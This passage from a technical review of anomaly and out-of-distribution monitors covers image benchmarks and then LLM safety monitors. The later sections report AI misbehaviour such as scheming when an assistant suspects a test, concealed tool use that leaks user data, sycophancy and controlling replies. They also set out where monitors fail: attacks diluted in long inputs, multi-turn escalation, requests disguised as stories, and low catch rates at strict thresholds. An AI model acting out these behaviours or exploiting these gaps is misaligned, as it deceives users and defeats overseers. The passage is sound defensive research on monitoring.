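4. For a new image, take the class that the classifier predicts, and compute $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean along its 16 axes.
5. Put $z$ and the existing anomaly score $s$ on the same scale, and add half of $z$ to the score:

$$S(x) = \frac{s(x) - \nu_s}{\tau_s} + 0.5\,\frac{z(x) - \nu_z}{\tau_z}$$

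Here $\nu$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of each score on normal validation images that the classifier gets right.

With only 16 directions, each class can have its own covariance matrix, and the sum contains much less noise. In the earlier example with 768 directions, the monitor flagged 8% of the inputs shifted by 3 standard deviations in one direction. With 16 directions, the same calculation gives about 40%. A shift outside the 16 directions doesn't affect $z$, so it makes sense to add $z$ to another score rather than use it alone.

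Shin and Kim added $z$ to the 18 detectors on seven networks, and the near-OOD AUROC rose for all 126 detector-network pairs. The average gain per network ranged from 3.1 to 7.8 points, but weak detectors gained the most. On ViT-B/16, the energy score rose from 62.4% to 73.3%, while Mahalanobis++ rose only from 79.9% to 81.1%. On ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ rose from 74.7% to 78.2%. The best combination of a detector with $z$ on each of the three main networks reached 81.3% to 81.6%, 1.4 to 3.2 points above the best single detector.

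Some of the gain comes from combining any two scores. On ViT-B/16, adding $z$ raised the near-OOD AUROC by 6.5 points on average, while adding an existing detector instead raised it by 3.9. On Wide-ResNet50-2, the gains were 3.1 and 2.9 points. But adding $z$ also improved all 714 pairs of existing detectors that Shin and Kim tried, so it seems to contain information that the other scores lack.

The choice of directions matters. With 16 random directions, PLUS gave no near-OOD gain over Mahalanobis++ alone. The autoencoder itself matters less. When Shin and Kim instead used the main directions of variation in each class's features, results were slightly better on two of the three main networks and 1.5 points worse on ResNet-50.

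Far-OOD detection also improved in 321 of 378 single-dataset results. The losses were at most about 1 point in the far-OOD averages on the three main networks, and about 1.8 points on any single dataset. Most of the losses were in detectors that were already very good at far-OOD detection. With PLUS, Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16 gained 1.2 points on near-OOD images and lost 1.0 on far-OOD ones, and its average over the five datasets fell from 87.9% to 87.8%. PLUS may still be worth using with this detector if subtle shifts are the main concern, since it adds at most 0.2% to the classifier's running time.

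### Detectors built on vision-language models

With CLIP and similar models, a monitor can compare an image with the names of things that are not normal classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a detector called InterNeg. InterNeg searches a large dictionary for words that are further from the average image of every normal class than that class's own name is, and keeps the 2,000 furthest as "negative" words. It scores an image by the share of its total similarity that goes to the normal class names rather than the negative words. When InterNeg identifies a test image as foreign with high confidence, it also converts the image into an extra negative text for scoring later images.

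This approach has improved quickly. On the ImageNet test, MCM, an older method that uses only the normal class names, has a near AUROC of 60.1% and a far AUROC of 84.8%. NegLabel, which introduced negative words, has 75.2% and 94.9%, and InterNeg has 82.2% and 96.7%. InterNeg scores higher than Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16 in both categories, but its gap between near and far is wider, at 14.5 points compared with 13.4. InterNeg is also better than Mahalanobis++ on SSB-hard (80.2% against 72.6%) but worse on NINCO (84.2% against 87.2%).

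InterNeg's FPR95 of 65.4% on near-OOD images isn't comparable to the 65.6% for Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16. Xu's team counts normal images as positive, so InterNeg's figure is a miss rate.

InterNeg also benefits from seeing many foreign images during the test. On four far-OOD datasets, choosing better negative words raised the AUROC from 94.2% to 94.6%, and learning from the test images raised it to 97.4%. In most deployments, foreign images are much rarer than in a benchmark. InterNeg still beat its closest rival on test streams with up to 1,000 normal images for every foreign one, but those foreign images were far-OOD scenes.

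*ReMaD* uses only the image half of such models. It removes low-variance directions from their features, then computes the Mahalanobis distance. With three models from different developers, the ImageNet results were 66% to 76% for near-OOD images and 82% to 91% for far-OOD ones. On microscope images of breast tumour cells, the results were 99.6% to 100% for far-OOD images and 82% to 89% for images from other parts of the same collection.

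Another option is to use a multimodal language model to suggest what foreign things might turn up. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MM-OOD, in which the model is given a typical image from each normal class and names similar classes that are missing. This suits near-OOD detection, but the suggestions are too close to the image to help with far-OOD detection. For that, MM-OOD needs a separate procedure, in which an image generator first produces an unrelated image. A team using MM-OOD therefore has to know which kind of shift to expect, or run both procedures.

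The far-OOD results for MM-OOD also show that some far-OOD tests now barely distinguish between methods. With birds, cars, food and pets as the normal data, MM-OOD had an average AUROC of 99.56%, compared with 99.54% for using the largest logit as the score.

### Foreign images that contain normal objects

A test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection assumes that none of the OOD images show a class from the training data. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this on 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. In Places, a popular set of scenes, 59.5% of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class.

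Some errors come from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from individual photographs, such as those of zebras, an ImageNet class, in the "striped" category of Textures.

Better classifiers can score worse on such images. In one example, a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, has oranges in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the monitor based on its softmax score accepted the image, and the test counted a miss. A weaker ResNet-50 didn't recognise the oranges and classified the image as "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the test counted the image as correctly detected as foreign.

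Removing the contaminated images from Species, a set of animals, plants and fungi, lowered the Mahalanobis distance's miss rate on foreign images by 33 percentage points and the softmax score's by 26. The contamination had therefore made both methods look worse and hidden part of the difference between them.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO to avoid this problem. They chose classes that should be hard to detect as novel, such as the northern elephant seal, which resembles ImageNet's sea lion but belongs to a different family. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen to remind them which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes it might contain. They removed any image that showed even part of an object from those classes, and any they weren't sure about.

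The next table puts their contamination figures beside Shin and Kim's results for Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16:

| Dataset | Group | Images with a normal object | AUROC | Normal images flagged to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 41.6% | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| NINCO | near | removed by hand | 87.2% | 47.2% |
| Textures | far | 25.6% | 90.9% | 31.7% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 4.9% | 92.7% | 26.2% |
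| iNaturalist | far | 2.5% | 96.2% | 16.8% |

NINCO's AUROC is closer to Textures' than to SSB-hard's, so much of the gap between the near and far averages comes from SSB-hard. Some of SSB-hard's difficulty is probably label error. If its contaminated images got the same scores as normal images, the AUROC on them would be 50%. The AUROC on the remaining 58.4% would have to be about 89% to give 72.6% overall, slightly better than on NINCO.

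That assumption is too generous. The same calculation for Textures gives 105%, which is impossible, so the monitor must treat at least some contaminated images as foreign, perhaps because the normal object is small or partly hidden. The true figure for SSB-hard is probably between 73% and 89%. The contamination may also differ slightly in OpenOOD's copy, which has 980 of the original 1,000 categories. Even so, a real gap remains, because the monitor has to flag almost half of all normal images to catch 95% of the clean NINCO images.

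### Fitting a monitor to the OOD datasets

A monitor can also look better than it is because its developers fitted it to the same kind of OOD data they tested it on. The usual safeguard is to fit on one half of an OOD dataset and test on the other. This prevents the monitor from scoring well by memorising individual images, but it can still learn to recognise the dataset. For example, a monitor fitted on half of Textures might learn to detect close-up photographs of surfaces. It would then work very well on the other half but fail to detect a photograph of a wolf.

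Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much difference this makes. They fitted the same kinds of monitor in two ways, and tested both on the same images. In the first, the monitor learned from the other half of the dataset in the test. In the second, it learned only from other OOD datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks:

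| What was fitted | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear fit on the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The first row shows VarRatio, a score that compares the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. It uses the same two quantities as *MahaVar* but has no constant to tune.

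On ImageNet, the linear fit on the features seems to improve on VarRatio by almost 10 points, but the gain shrinks to 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of almost 14 points becomes a loss of 6. The difference is even more obvious when the threshold is fixed to accept 95% of normal images. The ImageNet monitor then seems to miss 5% of OOD images, but it misses 35% of those from a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 26% and 80%.

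For a linear monitor, the size of the effect has a simple formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average normal image to the average image of dataset $t$, measured in feature space in units of the normal spread. A monitor fitted on dataset $t$ looks in exactly this direction. A monitor fitted on the other datasets looks in their average direction, which is at an angle $\theta_t$ to it. The separation between normal and OOD scores is then smaller by

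$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

For example, if a dataset is 2 units away and the angle is 60 degrees, the monitor fitted on that dataset separates its images from normal ones by 2 units, and the monitor fitted on the others separates them by 1. If all OOD datasets lay in the same direction, no separation would be lost. Over 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network, the formula's predictions correlated with the measured losses at 0.975. A team can therefore estimate the loss from the data it already has for fitting.

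The angle depends mostly on whether the monitor can identify which normal class an image is near. Lee and Kang gave one monitor an image's distances to every class in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted from smallest to largest. With the fixed order, a monitor can learn that images near the husky class are suspicious, which helps only if the next OOD dataset also contains animals like huskies. On ImageNet, the AUROC was too high by 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with the sorted list. On CIFAR-100, the two figures were 16.8 and 6.8.

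The result doesn't rule out all tuning. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation dataset did not measurably exaggerate results on either benchmark. Fitting on more OOD datasets also reduced the exaggeration, which was still shrinking at the largest number tested. But a more flexible fit on the same dataset, like the oracle of Li and colleagues, shows what information the features contain, not how well a deployed monitor will work.

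### Averages that hide a loss

One overall average can rise while near-OOD detection gets worse. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) develop the idea of drawing boxes around the features of normal images. On CIFAR-100, they started with the last layer before the output and added features from earlier layers:

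| Layers used | Far-OOD | Near-OOD | Average over all six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer before the output | 83.5% | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| The same, plus four earlier layers | 89.9% | 76.2% | 85.3% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the benchmark has four far datasets and two near ones. Earlier layers respond to colours, edges and fine textures, which are unusual in house numbers but not in photographs of similar objects. A developer who looked only at the overall average would add the earlier layers and make the monitor worse at detecting subtle shifts.

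Averages over networks can also hide failures. In Lee and Kang's comparison, the energy score had an average AUROC of 75.8% over the 11 ImageNet networks, but its AUROC on individual networks ranged from 52.5% to 90.4%. An operator uses only one of these networks, so the average may be a poor guide to how well their monitor will work.

### A test protocol

These problems suggest a fairly simple procedure for testing an image monitor:

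1. Use at least three near-OOD sets, from more than one source. For ImageNet, a third could be ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 31,807 hand-selected images from 637 classes. For a specialised system, add real examples of similar things to the held-out classes.
2. Look at about 400 random images from each foreign set. If 5% of them contain a normal object, the true share is probably between 3% and 7%. If the share is much higher, clean the whole set or replace it.
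3. Add altered images of the normal classes that the system should handle, and count alarms on them as false alarms.
4. Choose all settings on normal data if possible, or tune one constant on a separate OOD dataset. If the monitor needs a more flexible fit, hold out one whole dataset at a time. Hold out related datasets together: SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both come from ImageNet-21K, so a monitor fitted on one has an advantage on the other.
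5. Report every dataset separately, followed by the near and far averages. Beside each average, give the worst dataset and the worst result over several networks or training runs.
6. Give the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that the operators could accept. If the report also includes FPR95, say which class was positive.

For Mahalanobis++ on ViT-B/16, the overall AUROC is 88%. A breakdown would give 93% for far-OOD images, 80% for near-OOD images and 73% for the worst dataset, and would note that up to two fifths of the images in that dataset may not be OOD.

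## Testing a monitor on text and on language models

Text monitors share the main weakness of image monitors, in that they often give a normal score to a harmful request written in ordinary words. But they also miss some shifts that any reader would notice, such as film reviews twelve times as long as the normal ones, or an attack buried in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of code. So the pattern found with images, where monitors catch obvious shifts and miss subtle ones, holds only partly for language.

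### Near and far in text

A text can change in topic, style, language or purpose, and each can change without the others. Suppose a bank runs an assistant, and the monitor's reference data are ordinary customer questions in English:

| New text | What is new | Should the monitor flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a lasagne recipe | Topic | Perhaps, since the assistant has no reason to answer |
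| A question about card fees in slang or in Swahili | Style or language | Usually not |
| A request to transfer a pension, which the assistant can't do | Intent, within a familiar topic | Yes, so that a person can take over |
| A polite question about opening an account in a relative's name without telling them | Harmful purpose | Yes |

The recipe and the Swahili question are far from the reference data in wording, while the pension text and the relative's account are near it. So a distance score is least likely to flag the two texts that most need an alarm. With a language model, the prompt can also be entirely normal while the problem lies in the model's reply.

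### What fine-tuning does to a text classifier

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested changes of meaning and changes of style separately. The meaning tests held out some classes of a dataset, such as certain news topics or requests to an assistant. The style tests kept the task but changed the source, for example from short film-review snippets to full reviews. Most of the detectors used RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters, either only pretrained or also fine-tuned on the normal classes.

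They also tested perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, token by token. The table gives the share of OOD texts missed, with thresholds that accept 95% of normal texts:

| Score | New style or source | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| Perplexity | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained features | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned features | 81.0% | 33.9% |
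| GNOME (both distances) | 36.9% | 36.1% |

Fine-tuning halved the misses on new classes and nearly tripled those on new styles. The worst case was an obvious shift, from normal review snippets averaging 19 tokens to OOD reviews averaging 230. The distance missed 0.01% of the long reviews with pretrained features and 91.3% with fine-tuned ones.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning discards information about length, which doesn't help to tell a good review from a bad one. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers on the features to predict sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Both predictions became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and detection of the long reviews got worse too. This is only a correlation, but a second test supports the explanation. A training method meant to preserve the pretrained features cut the misses on new styles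 from 81% to 60%, but raised those on new classes from 34% to 42%.

RoBERTa is old and small, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to current models. But the trade-off resembles the one between frozen DINOv2 and fine-tuned image features. Li and colleagues saw a similar failure with BART, another older language model, where most of the text from two related datasets passed as familiar.

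GNOME, the remedy in the last row, puts the two distances on the same scale and averages them:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\text{pre}}(x) - \mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{\mathrm{MD}_{\text{ft}}(x) - \mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on normal validation texts. GNOME needs one extra pass through the pretrained model. Averaging the distances from five fine-tuned models, which uses more computation on the same kind of features, still missed 55% of OOD texts overall, against 36.5% for GNOME. But GNOME is a compromise, and it missed about 64% of the held-out news topics, where a new topic comes from the same source as the old ones and often shares their vocabulary.

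### A benchmark of alignment failures

A monitor for a chatbot has to catch bad behaviour by the model, including kinds that its developers didn't foresee. This is hard to test, because existing safety classifiers have already trained on most known failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, got around the problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They then tested on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of that set:

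- Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
- Missing tools: the assistant pretends that a function exists, or that a failed function call worked.
- Hidden tool use: the assistant takes an action, such as sending user data to a third party, and conceals it.
- Insecure code: the assistant answers a programming question with code that has security holes.
- Scheming: the assistant's reasoning shows that it suspects a test, and it changes its behaviour to pursue a harmful long-term plan.
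- Extreme sycophancy: the assistant flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe.
- Controlling: the assistant tries to direct the user's life, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife.

In the last three sets, the prompts come from the same source as the training data and only the replies are new.

The main monitor was a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with two novelty scores. One was the perplexity of the whole conversation under a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance from the average safe conversation, using the guard model's own features at the last token. The combined score is

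$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice used no examples of the new failures. Each threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. These are the detection rates with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
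|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
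| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's own averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both novelty scores added, because they include the familiar unsafe conversations. Without those conversations, the gain from adding the scores is slightly larger, at about 8 points, and comes mostly from jailbreaks and scheming. The main results report the novelty scores only in combination with a guard, so they don't show how much either score would catch alone.

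A guard model does well on new failures that are close to its training data, provided they are close to the unsafe examples. When Feng and colleagues plotted the guard's features, familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe, and sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line. The function calls and insecure code lay well off it. Adding the Mahalanobis distance gave its largest relative gains on these sets, as the paper notes, but a rise from 0% to 1.8% is very small in absolute terms.

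Perplexity failed on the tool-use sets because it averages over the conversation. A flattering reply contains many unlikely tokens, but a false report about a function call may contain only a few. In a 500-token conversation where an ordinary token adds 2 to the total, five tokens that add 10 each raise the average from 2 to only 2.08. The same dilution hides a small shift in a sum over 768 directions.

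The Mahalanobis distance has a different problem. The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, and the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, compared with 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. It reacted to obvious novelty and missed the harm. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data cut these false alarms to 7.6% without lowering average detection. So the false alarms are easy to fix one kind at a time, but operators first have to notice each kind and confirm that it is harmless.

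Some obvious alternatives did worse. Taking the highest score from five guard models didn't help, because they nearly always agreed. A general instruction-following model, prompted to rate each conversation against a set of written principles, caught only 14% of the new failures on average. More varied training data helped with some failures but not others. With the smallest Gemma model, adding the other six failure types to the training set raised detection of scheming to 70%, while six separate guards, each trained with just one of those types, could together catch only 36%. For sycophancy, the guard trained on all the other types caught 43%, and the separate guards together caught 50%.

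The size of the gain from novelty scores is also uncertain. At a stricter threshold of 0.5% false alarms, it shrinks to between 1 and 2 points. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both novelty scores slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard without them. But the two scores added only 0.4 points to the largest Gemma model, perhaps because Feng and colleagues hadn't adjusted the training settings for its size. All of these models date from 2024.

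### Modelling safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, make the strongest case for novelty detection in language. Their monitor, T3, learns only from safe prompts and treats any clear departure from them as a possible threat, so it needs no list of known attacks. It converts each prompt into a vector with each of three public embedding models, and takes four measurements in each vector space. Two measure whether the new prompt lies close to the safe reference prompts. The other two use a ball centred on the new prompt that extends to its $k$-th nearest neighbour *among the other prompts under test*, and measure how many safe reference prompts fall inside. T3 then computes an anomaly score from these 12 numbers, using a simple model fitted on safe data.

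The table gives AUROC for one version of T3, for DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, and for the Mahalanobis distance on a single embedding:

| Harmful text | T3 | DuoGuard | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| AdvBench (blunt harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 82.4% | 27.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 68.2% | 53.6% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 80.1% | 41.5% |
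| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 85.3% | 25.2% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 84.2% | 22.9% |

The best results are on far-OOD text. The safe prompts are instructions and questions for an AI assistant, while OffensEval consists of tweets. The test contains no harmless tweets, so a monitor that flagged every tweet would get a nearly perfect score. The results in other languages have a similar weakness because the safe prompts weren't matched to the language of the harmful ones. Given what happened with Swahili, a test of harmless Japanese prompts would be more informative than another test of harmful ones.

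T3 is much weaker on the near cases in the tests. XSTest's harmful requests closely resemble harmless ones in wording, and T3 barely beats guessing on them, while DuoGuard does fairly well. The plain Mahalanobis distance scores below 50% on four of the five sets of harmful requests in the table, so those requests tended to look *more* typical than the safe prompts. This may be because short, plainly worded instructions are closer to the average than the varied questions that real users ask.

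Ganguly and colleagues tried two harder near cases. In the first, the safe data were the replies that people had preferred in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, and the OOD data were the rejected replies. No method did much better than chance. The two replies can differ by a single word, and many of the "safe" ones contain profanity, so we can learn little about monitors from this test. The second case used harmful requests that a method called HILL had rewritten as innocent-looking study questions, and T3 had an AUROC of 98%. This is a success on text designed to look normal, but there were only 46 such prompts. They all came from one rewriting method, so T3 may have detected phrasing they shared.

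The paper defines FPR95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the monitor catches 95% of harmful ones, but its figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when 5% of safe ones are flagged. On OR-Bench, which had 1,500 safe and 600 toxic test prompts, one reported value is 22.17%. That is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives it. The 4.35% reported for HILL is 2 of the 46 harmful prompts and can't be a share of the 250 safe ones. If the figures are miss rates, T3 misses 2% of the offensive tweets, 59% of HarmBench and 88% of XSTest. The paper also takes the low figure on OR-Bench as evidence of fewer needless refusals, which a miss rate can't show.

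T3's low error rates may also depend on harmful prompts being common in the test data. Two of its four measurements use the other prompts under test, and adding them reduced the error rate from between 20% and 35% to 1% or 2%. In a benchmark, a hateful tweet has thousands of similar tweets around it, so its ball is small and contains no safe prompts. In deployment, the same tweet might arrive among ordinary questions, in which case its ball would be larger and could contain many safe prompts. The paper doesn't test how T3 performs when harmful prompts are rare. Until someone does, the higher error rates are probably the better guide to its performance in deployment.

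### Probes on long and multi-turn inputs

Training on known attacks avoids some of these problems, but the detector still has to cope with new forms of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, so they add very little computation. Google drew on the findings when it deployed such probes in Gemini, which makes this the evidence closest to real use.

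The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages them:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is a learned direction. Suppose an attack has 200 tokens that score 10 each, and harmless tokens score −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the average is 4.5. If the same attack sits inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average is about −0.998, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack.

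An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the whole input. A rolling probe takes the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the length of the rest matters less. Kramár and colleagues trained all but one of the probes below on short inputs and multi-turn conversations only:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
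|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest token only | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

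The rolling probe solves most of the length problem without training on long examples. Including those examples made training take 22 times the resources. Using only the highest token score catches nearly every attack but flags 44% of harmless long inputs, because at least one token in a million is almost certain to score high by chance.

The other columns show cases closer to the subtle shifts in images. The multi-turn attacks begin with innocent questions and gradually become malicious. The rolling probe missed a quarter of them, even though its training data included such conversations. In the rewritten attacks, another model hid the request inside a story, and the probe missed 42% of them. These figures depend partly on the threshold, since the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. But even Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the whole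 text, missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks.

When the probe handled the clear cases and sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than with either alone, although the error bars overlap widely. Some of the test sets are also small. The false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contained only 61 conversations.

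### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A monitor can also fail because normal inputs resemble attacks. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to try to override the operator's instructions to a language model. One of their test sets pairs 339 injections with 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection that deliberately uses words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "system".

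LLM Guard, a publicly available safety toolkit, includes a scanner for prompt injections. On this set, the scanner caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and one at 5%, which allows about 17 false alarms. But on a larger set with more ordinary harmless prompts, it had the best AUROC of the detectors compared and caught the most attacks at both false-alarm rates. The attacks also differ between the two sets, but the harmless look-alikes are the most likely reason the scanner did so poorly on the smaller set.

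An experiment with a much simpler detector supports this. The detector scores prompts by the words and word pairs they contain, and it caught 23% of the attacks in the hard set at a 1% false alarm rate. Akinrele and Gowda then added flags for typical attack phrases, such as references to the system prompt. The flags improved the AUROC on familiar data, but detection on the hard set fell to 1%, presumably because the harmless prompts set off the flags too.

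No detector was best on every test. On a test of harmful requests against ordinary instructions, fine-tuned language models caught up to 46% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, while the word-based detector caught 11%. On the hard set, one of the fine-tuned models caught 60% on average at a 5% false alarm rate, but with a standard deviation of 37 points across three random splits of the training data. Akinrele and Gowda trained each of their detectors on only 694 prompts, so a larger training set might well change the ranking. The small training set wouldn't explain the result for LLM Guard, which came already trained.

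For the bank's assistant, the most useful test data would be harmless questions matched to each attack in language, length and vocabulary. The test should include a question from someone who manages a parent's money with the parent's consent, to match the request to open an account in a relative's name without telling them. If the monitor gives both the same score, no threshold can separate them.

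## Setting the alarm threshold

Operators usually need a threshold that flags few normal inputs. At such a threshold, a monitor with a good AUROC can still miss most of the cases it should catch.

### From AUROC to a detection rate

Suppose the anomaly scores of normal and shifted inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the average shifted score is $d'$ standard deviations higher. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, give the formulas for this case:

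$$\text{detection rate} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate}) + d'\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. An AUROC of 80% corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.19. A threshold with 5% false alarms lies 1.64 standard deviations above the normal average. That is 0.45 standard deviations above the shifted average, so only 32% of shifted inputs exceed it. The table compares this monitor with one whose AUROC is 93%. Good monitors on ImageNet have AUROCs of roughly 80% for near-OOD inputs and 93% for far-OOD inputs.

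| False-alarm rate | Detection rate, AUROC 80% | Detection rate, AUROC 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 89% |
| 5% | 32% | 67% |
| 1% | 13% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 16% |

Suppose a system handles 100,000 tasks, of which 100 are shifted. At the 5% setting, the first monitor catches about 32 of the shifted tasks and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 155 is real. If reviewers have time for only about 100 false alarms, the first monitor catches three shifted tasks and the second catches 16.

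Real scores can do much worse than these formulas predict. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activations. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. On Meta's Llama-3, its AUROC was 91.8% for a family of attacks that add a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request. The formulas predict that MTK would catch more than half of these attacks at a 5% threshold, but it caught 1 of 500.

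This can happen if the attacks all get nearly the same score. For example, if every attack scores higher than 92% of normal prompts but lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 92%, yet a threshold that flags 5% of normal prompts misses every attack. Something close to this happened on Llama-2, where detection of the same family jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Testing a few thresholds on either side of the chosen one is worthwhile, because a small change may matter this much.

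In tests on four language models and 12 families of attack, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average for any model when the threshold was meant to give 1% false alarms. Yet the average AUROC was as high as 96%.

### False alarms over many steps

The problem gets worse for an agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or opening web pages. If the monitor checks every step, each one is another chance of a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of $p$ per step and $n$ independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

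$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A false alarm rate of 5% per step becomes 23% over five steps, 40% over 10 and 64% over 20. To keep the rate at 5% for a whole 20-step task, the operators would have to lower the per-step rate to 0.26%. If only one step of the task is bad, the monitor with an AUROC of 80% would then catch it 5% of the time instead of 32%, and the one with 93% would catch it 24% of the time instead of 67%.

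Steps in the same task are rarely independent. A task with unusual but harmless wording may set off the monitor at every step, while most tasks never do. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that if we don't know how the steps depend on each other, a 5% false alarm rate per step could mean that anywhere from 5% to 50% of normal 10-step tasks set off an alarm. More data on individual steps can't narrow this range. Operators have to measure whole tasks by taking the highest score in each normal task and setting the threshold so that only 5% of these maximums exceed it.

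In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set a single threshold in this way for whole solutions to maths problems and whole conversations. They compared it with a more complex method that learns a separate statistical model for each step and combines the evidence. The complex method sometimes caught more bad outputs. The single threshold raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through an incorrect maths solution, which is more useful if the alarm can stop the output.

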